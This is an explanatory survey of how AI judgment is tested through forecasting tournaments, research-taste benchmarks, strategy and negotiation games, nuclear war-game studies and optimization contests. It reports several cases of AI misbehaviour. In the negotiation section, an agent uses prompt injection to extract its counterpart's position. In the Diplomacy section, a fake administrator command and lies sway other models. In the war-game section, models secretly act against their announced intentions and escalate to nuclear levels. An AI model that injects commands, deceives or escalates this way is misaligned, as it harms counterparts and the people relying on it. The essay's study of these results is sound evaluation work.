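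Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may come from a shared preference for safe experiments, which would make the agents look better than they were. The auditors ranked the experiments after seeing the results, and they favoured obvious follow-ups and experiments that had passed. The agents' first choices passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same limited budget to spend on their own proposals, which would provide a human baseline and give the ranking consequences.

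### Problem choice and scale

Running an experiment can show that an idea works without showing that the problem was worth solving. In the studies that compare pairs of ideas, a published paper or leaderboard supplies both the problem and the two options, so a model gets no credit for thinking of a better third option. TasteVal sets the problem in advance, and usually the measure of success too. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that models may be improving more slowly at choosing problems than at the skills tested. The agents in rTaste do choose their own questions, but the value of those questions is still a matter of opinion. Running experiments has therefore provided a good ground truth for much of tactical taste, but not for strategic taste.

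Even for tactical taste, TasteVal's experiments are much smaller than those at leading AI companies. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, its 40 hours of computing cost $100, and scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so it could still do well after several bad ones. Someone planning a months-long training run on thousands of processors may get only one attempt, and has to judge from small trials whether a method will work at full size. Large labs also run many experiments at once, while TasteVal allows only one at a time, which favors models that learn from each result before choosing the next experiment.

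The exact budget may not matter much. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut it from 40 hours to 10, the ranking of the models barely changed. But both budgets are tiny compared with a frontier training run, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking would hold at that scale.

Decisions that AI companies leave to agents could eventually provide a better test, but there may be few to study so far. Kanke cites an early 2026 METR assessment of four frontier labs, which found no sign that any of them let agents set its research agenda or budget.

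## Forecasting tournaments as a test of judgment

In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate how likely various future events are, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. This tests judgment without contamination, because a model can't be trained on the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. The scores also depend on what happened rather than on expert opinion. If the questions resolve within months, a tournament can collect the hundreds of outcomes needed to distinguish skill from luck.

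Choosing a strategy or a research project involves predicting what will happen, so forecasting is a natural proxy for judgment. How good a proxy it is depends on what a system has to do to score well.

### From a question to a score

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") compete with one another and with professional forecasters. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. It came with background information, criteria for settling it and fine print for awkward cases. Bots gather news and submit a probability. Metaculus gives all its own bots the same prompt, with instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. After the deadline, it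 scores the forecasts, leaving out questions with resolution problems.

The simplest score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which Kanke also used for agents' predictions about their own experiments:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

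Forecasters cannot expect to gain by exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they claimed to be certain it would happen, they would expect a worse score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

Raw Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% forecast. For these questions, the difficulty estimate is the Brier score of the market price. If the price implies 60%, a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 =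 −0.07, which is better than the market. If the event doesn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13, which is worse.

Metaculus compares forecasters directly, using logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, the *head-to-head score* of a bot team against a team of professionals is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 70%, the professionals said 80% and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it didn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. A *peer score* averages the same comparison over all the other participants. Zero means equal accuracy on both scores, and a positive number means the forecaster did better than the competition.

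### Parity with a panel from 2024

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the two halves count equally. The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 of them answered one set of questions in July 2024, and that 521 dataset questions and 57 market questions from that set had resolved by August 2026.

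The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports July 2026 results in which several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from this panel in accuracy. The best system, from the British startup Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model turn them into a final answer. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%.

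Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because they often involve one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data. The result came sooner than many people expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028.

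The headline overstates the evidence for parity. Finding no significant difference does not show that the difference is zero, and 57 market questions are too few to detect a modest one. The institute warns that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also warns that the rankings may change as more questions resolve.

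On a separate early leaderboard, based only on dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters in July. The institute says such early rankings are robust, but changes in the spring give some reason for doubt. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

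Good Judgment is the most persistent critic of the comparison. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it would lose business if clients decided that AI was just as good. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that a two-year-old measurement of human performance is a poor benchmark for AI systems that keep improving. It also says the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, mostly alone and with few chances to update their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. Developers, meanwhile, have had two years to study how ForecastBench generates its dataset questions. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions.

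These are reasonable objections, and the institute had already acknowledged the age of the baseline. The teamwork objection is less damaging because it mostly concerns how well people could do under better conditions, not how accurate the AI forecasts are. The institute planned a new superforecaster panel for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. No results from the new panel seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that another panel of the same kind would also become outdated, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

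### Professionals and bots on the same questions

FutureEval avoids relying on an old baseline by having ten professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots in each tournament. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the questions used for the comparison could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

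| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means giving it about 1% less. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not overtake the professionals until mid-2027.

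*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest result. Its p-value of 0.935 implies the approximate interval in the table. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is not stronger evidence of parity. The summer result is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

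Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. These rankings add up the scores from all questions, which penalises bots that miss some. In spring, one bot had a slightly higher average score than the sixth-placed professional but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus also warns that luck can easily affect the order when so many individuals compete.

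Near-parity therefore applies to a team of specialised systems, not to every language model. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.08. Scaffolds and elicitation also seem to matter more than they used to. Metaculus's own bots, which combine a model with a news service and a fixed prompt, reached the top ten in every earlier tournament but not in spring 2026.

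On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This result is less informative than FutureEval, because the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled. While the Cup was still under way, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compared such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, and so had an incentive to present them as more significant. In FutureEval's summer tournament, four professionals beat every bot.

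### Could a system just copy the market?

A forecaster can score well by repeating someone else's judgment. ForecastBench gives participants a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculated that a system that copied the market price it was shown would have scored about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

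The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so neither had just copied the price in the prompt. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, and chance alone could produce about two such results.

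Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human baseline. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for scoring well on much of the same data. However, the test was harder than Dominus's summary implies, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the ten-day-old price in the prompts. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched the price they were given.

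Tao, Li and Fan (2026) deal with copying another way in *FORECASTGYM*, by hiding the market price from the models. They collected 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, leaving out any that traders considered more than 90% or less than 10% likely. Every two days, they ran the same kinds of searches on four search services and saved the results. After the events, models read the saved results in order and made forecasts.

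| Forecaster | Brier score on the last forecast |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

Every model did worse than the market by a statistically significant margin across all its forecasts. Averaging the four main models' forecasts did not help. Betting on a model's forecast whenever it differed from the market price by more than 5 percentage points lost money with every model. Without the search results, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%.

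These results don't contradict Cassi's. ForecastGym uses a simple agent that cannot choose its own searches, and it did not test specialised forecasting systems or models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The market price is also an unusually demanding human baseline because it combines the knowledge of many traders with money at stake, so a system can match a skilled forecaster and still do worse than the market.

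Several companies claim to have beaten the market. FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, reportedly gained 6% between June and September 2026. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million over seven months, which the Hindustan Times describes as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on Astral Codex Ten, a founder claims to be beating the stock market by 25%.

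A long record of profits would be excellent evidence that a system predicts better than the market. These reports are weaker evidence, because people are more likely to talk about large gains than losses, and a 6% gain over a few months could easily be luck. A trader might also profit by reacting to news faster than others, which is valuable but isn't the same as better judgment. None of the claims comes with an independently checked record of every forecast or trade.

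### Why tests on past questions leak the answers

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often use *backtests*, in which a model forecasts past events as if from a date before they happened. Because the events have already happened, a model can find the answers in two ways. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2022 football World Cup. A current model may name Argentina as the winner with near-certainty because its training data includes reports of the final. A model trained before the final can still find such reports if it has a search tool.

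Restricting searches to older pages doesn't solve the second problem. Tao and colleagues repeated the searches for 60 questions with known outcomes, telling the search services to return only pages from before the forecast date. With one service, the results practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Many pages have no date, and others keep their original date after their content changes, as when a match preview is later rewritten to report the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved a Brier score of 0.080 with these leaked results and 0.224 with results saved before the events. Anyone relying on the first figure would conclude that the model was far better than the market.

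Even a hint of the answer can greatly improve a score. Suppose that, without any leaked information, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, its score improves to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives a general rule for this effect. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the correct answer, it removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier score, which is three-quarters when the forecast moves halfway.

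Testers often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't establish leakage. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which would normally suggest leakage. The likely reason is that a model's background knowledge gradually goes out of date, so it helps less with later events.

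Testers can check whether a model saw the answers in training by looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at its training cutoff, since accuracy that doesn't depend on having seen the answers should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. If the model can search, testers can restrict it to a frozen archive. Ye and colleagues let models search only Reddit posts written before the forecast date, which improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models. But they chose events that the archive covered well, so the gain may not extend to events that few people discussed in advance.

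### Research effort or judgment?

Even with the market price hidden, a live forecast's score can depend on access to information as well as judgment. In ForecastGym, changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when given the same evidence. Tao and colleagues also had a model examine the forecasts that were much worse than the market's. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecaster had not seen as to information the forecaster had misread. The analysis relied on a single AI judge that had access to the outcomes, but it is consistent with the effect of changing the search service.

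Some of the errors do look like poor judgment. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model's input included the information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if exactly 226 ships passed through. The market put the chance of this at 6%, but three of the models forecast 43% to 60%.

Telling the Future argues that hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than its author used to believe. It says people rely on such judgment partly because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour. For example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Because thorough research can raise a forecasting score, a high score is weaker evidence of good judgment in situations where there is little to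 look up. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants accurate probabilities.

### Posing questions, long horizons and decisions

Forecasting starts with choosing a question, but ForecastBench and FutureEval don't test this skill because their organisers supply every question. Good Judgment says that in its own trials, AI models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous criteria or missed the political context that would make an answer useful. It gives no figures, and its clients pay it to write forecasting questions.

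The tournaments also provide little evidence of skill at forecasting the distant future. ForecastBench has questions that resolve up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far had short horizons. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, and ForecastGym's markets were due to close within 14 days. Assuming that little will change often works well over such periods, and Metaculus prompts its bots to give extra weight to the status quo. That assumption is less safe over longer periods or in fast-changing fields. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Some experts treat these underestimates as a single error repeated across many related questions, while others suspect that the usual forecasting methods don't suit the field.

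Decisions also require *conditional forecasts*, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. According to the same post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi has since said it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, though that confidence is the company's own assessment and not a test result.

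Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. For example, a weak economy may help the opposition win an election and then stay weak after the vote. "If the opposition wins, the economy will probably be weak" would then be a good forecast, but not evidence that the opposition harms the economy. To measure cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

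A probability also settles a decision only after someone has worked out the options and what they are worth. Suppose a manufacturer faces a 30% chance of a strike that would cost it $4 million, and could avoid the loss by spending $1 million on extra stock. The stock is worth buying because it saves an average of 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million. At a 20% chance it would not be, so an accurate forecast is useful. But a forecasting tournament would score only the probability, not whether the forecaster thought of the extra stock, estimated the cost of a strike, or realised that a better pay offer might prevent one.

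## Strategy and negotiation games as stand-ins for strategic judgment

Unlike forecasting tournaments, which score predictions, games test decisions. A chess player, for example, chooses moves against an opponent and learns within hours whether those moves were good enough to win. Researchers have therefore used board games, simulated bargaining and war games to study how AI systems might handle business, diplomacy or military planning.

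### From wins to a rating

A game has fixed rules, so every player knows which moves are available, and a winner, so no expert panel has to judge the result. Software can play hundreds of games in the time a company takes to make one major decision, which largely removes the problem of small samples. Testers can also replay saved positions, as in the Freeciv experiments. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) replayed single turns of the board game Diplomacy between 30 and 120 times, using about one-eightieth of the text processing that complete games would have needed.

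If players meet often enough, testers can turn wins into a rating. Elo ratings give each player a number. The gap between two numbers predicts player A's expected score against player B, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 1600 and B's is 1500, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K controls how quickly ratings move. With K = 20, a win adds 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points to A's rating and subtracts the same number from B's. A loss would lower A's rating by more, 12.8 points, because A was the favourite.

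The rating formula uses only the gap between players' ratings, so a pool made up entirely of AI players has the same limit as GDPval-AA. Its ratings can't show whether the top model would beat a human beginner or a world champion. Testing that would require some of the models to play people of known strength. Even then, a single rating could mislead if a model wins by exploiting weaknesses that only AI opponents have.

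Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, ranks AI models against one another in this way. It opened in 2025 with a three-day chess exhibition among eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. The ranking comes from a larger set of games in which every model plays every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced over a hundred matches per pair, but Chessdom quotes the organisers as reporting more than 40 for the first chess ranking. Forty games give only a rough estimate for a single pair. If one model scored 75% without draws, the formula would put it 191 points ahead, with a 95% interval from about 80 to 350. Combining results from all the pairs makes the ratings more precise.

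Game Arena later added poker and Werewolf, in which players talk and vote to find the werewolves hidden among them. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf on 22 January 2026. Google says the models detected when a player's public claims didn't match that player's votes. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, the two models also led the platform's other rankings. Google made both the platform and the winning models. AI companies have released newer models since then. Catching another language model in a lie may also be easier or harder than catching a person.

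### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe, set in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Each player needs allies but has to guess when one of them will attack, because nothing forces players to keep their promises.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planning system and needed extensive training on games between people. Duffy and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributed its success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. A system can therefore do well at Diplomacy without being an especially good negotiator.

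Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined how long the tested model survived, how many supply centres (the territories that support armies) it held, and a bonus for winning early. Larger models generally did better, although some confidence intervals overlapped.

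When players could not negotiate by message, o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. When they could, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other players were on friendlier terms with o3, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would mean that better diplomacy did not lead to a better score.

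The choice of opponent also matters. *DipLLM* (2025) uses a similar design, without negotiation, to compare a specially trained language model with Cicero, placing one agent among six copies of its rival. This makes the comparison fair but reveals little about how an agent would cope with six different players. AI opponents can also behave oddly. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which everyone treated Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator command shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary tactic, though a human player would probably have dismissed it.

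### Bargaining in simulation and with real goods

Negotiation is easier to score than most strategy because a deal has a price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compared instructions rather than models.

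Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached deals more often but on worse terms, while agents with dominant instructions got better terms. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It ranked in the bottom 4% for how its counterparts rated the experience. The overall winner prepared thoroughly before each negotiation, reached a deal 81% of the time and did well on every measure. The choice of "best" agent therefore depended on how much weight the organisers gave to the other side's satisfaction.

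Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate against the agents. AI and human ratings of how a negotiation felt were moderately correlated (0.54), which is some evidence that the findings on warmth apply to people. But the 1,550 negotiations reported so far average only about six per agent, and the researchers estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

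Alongside this market, Anthropic ran three simulated ones with the same people and goods. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

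The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. Customer satisfaction may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent bargains.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that Opus bargains better than Haiku. But the real market used only Opus, so nobody carried out the deals from the mixed markets. Every agent was a version of Claude, and there is no human baseline because the employees never bargained for themselves. Prices also measure only part of the skill. For example, one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had.

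Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. This doesn't necessarily contradict the competition's finding about dominant agents, because a trial with 69 people could have been too small to detect a modest effect and the two studies used different models.

### Crises with no known right move

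Military planners have long used war games to explore crises, and several researchers have had language models play them. These studies could be measuring skill (making good decisions), disposition (a tendency to be aggressive or cautious) or play-acting (following the script of a role). The three are hard to tell apart when nobody knows the right decision.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national-security experts with three OpenAI models. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the US president during a fictional standoff with China near Taiwan. Each model played the same scenario by simulating discussions among a team of six. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so they compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 possible actions.

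GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Ranked by agreement with experts, the oldest and weakest model would be the best strategist. But GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which Lamparth and colleagues call a dangerous tendency. Avoiding escalation was one of those priorities, but it ranked below protecting American lives, so even this choice isn't clearly a mistake.

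The models played roles poorly. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing all the advisers as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the decisions. All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions more closely.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In three of the 21 games, a model played against itself. The table shows the results of the other 18, except for its last column, which covers all 21.

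| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Payne emphasises how much deadlines changed GPT-5.2, from a passive player that lost to one that often won. The win rates alone are weak evidence for this, because a change that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. GPT-5.2's behaviour is stronger evidence. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

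The last column may overstate the actual use of nuclear weapons because it appears to count every action at or above the tactical level, and some of the higher levels are only threats. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use." Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, when the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme.

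No model chose any of the eight options that made concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming." But the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Refusing to concede may simply have been good play, even though escalation also damaged a player's own forces.

Some of the behaviour also looks like play-acting. The instructions described one leader as "unpredictable" and his decision style as "intuitive with bravado." While playing this leader, Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado," and Claude, in the same role, mentioned its unpredictable reputation. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the differences between models are real, but it does much less to show that the overall level of aggression wasn't play-acting, because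 every model had the same roles and rules.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests disposition more directly. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios with fixed options and no correct answers, and eight models answered every version five times. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses to the escalation scenarios, but chose either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

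Both studies included GPT-5.2, so a difference between models can't explain why it seems far more restrained in this study. Part of the gap may arise because a game gives a player many chances to escalate, but a 2% chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. The rest may come from the reward for escalating, the pressure of a losing position and the way Payne counted nuclear use.

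A model with a disposition should at least answer the same question consistently. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, a model's five answers to a prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the prompts drew both nuclear and non-nuclear choices from the same model. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random. Averages were more stable, since 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in how they handled escalation. A model can therefore have a measurable tendency even though any single answer is a poor guide to it.

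These tendencies depend on the subject and on which country the model is advising. Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time, but it was the model most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the best advice may differ too.

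### From the game to the world

Strategic judgment includes thinking of options that nobody has listed. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The original format had forced them to either cooperate or refuse. Multiple-choice scenarios and most games don't test this ability, though negotiations in ordinary language test some of it.

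A game's designer also decides what counts as success, while a real strategist has to weigh consequences over years without a scoring formula. A country that gains territory by threatening nuclear war may lose its allies, and a company that drives too hard a bargain with a supplier may regret it when the contract comes up for renewal. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, and they note that warmth might matter more or less when the same parties meet again.

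Small changes in instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 Diplomacy games with basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that urged it to attack. The first result therefore reflected the instructions more than the model's limits. In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered much more than the owner's instructions. Stronger models may need less guidance, but the two tests are too different to establish that.

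There is little evidence on whether game scores predict performance elsewhere. Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between their Diplomacy scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. If the correlation covers the 13 models they benchmarked, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.88. The correlation suggests that Diplomacy partly measures general ability, but Chatbot Arena isn't a test of strategy. Payne sees parallels between the models' styles in the nuclear games and earlier models' styles in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, but this also compares one game with another. None of these studies compares models' game scores with how well the models handle real strategic decisions.

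Bargaining is probably the easiest place to make that comparison, because companies negotiate often and can measure the terms they get. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts. A company like Walmart could randomly assign different models to its suppliers and check whether the models that did best in simulations also got better terms. Nobody can run such a trial for a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues instead suggest collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios, which would show where models differ from experts but not which is right.

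## Live contests against human experts in open-ended optimization

In *open-ended optimization*, the best answer is unknown, but a program can score any proposed solution. For example, a courier company may not know the shortest possible route for its deliveries, but it can measure two routes and see which is shorter. Crew scheduling and factory planning pose similar problems. Testers don't need an answer key for these problems, and an AI system can keep scoring higher after it has passed the best human.

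### Scoring a route without knowing the best one

Suppose a courier starts at the point (0, 0) on a street grid, visits four customers and returns. The customers are at A (100, 400), B (500, 100), C (200, 500) and D (600, 200). The courier has to follow the streets, so the distance between two points is the horizontal difference plus the vertical difference. A delivery problem that Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *ALE-Bench* scores a route of length T with this formula, rounded to a whole number:

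score = 10⁸ / (1000 + T)

| Order of visits | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3,400 | 22,727 |
| A, C, B, D | 2,400 | 29,412 |
| A, C, D, B | 2,200 | 31,250 |

The first route crosses the city three times between customers. The second visits neighbours together but finishes at the customer farthest from the start, and the third fixes that. No route can be shorter than 2,200, because the courier must travel at least 600 east, 500 north and the same distances back.

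With four customers, a computer could check all 24 possible routes. In the real problem, the courier chooses 50 deliveries from 1,000 and has to collect each meal before dropping it off. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the deliveries, even before deciding on a route. That is too many to check, but the scoring formula still gives shorter routes more points. Scores can't rise forever, because a best route exists, but the winning score is usually below the maximum. Imajuku and colleagues note that participants often beat the best contest score by working on the problem after the contest ends.

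### From a new problem to a ranking

The Japanese company AtCoder runs 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year, each with about 1,000 participants. Heuristics are methods that find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Everyone receives the same new problem at the start, so there are no published solutions to memorise. Short contests last about four hours and long ones last one or two weeks.

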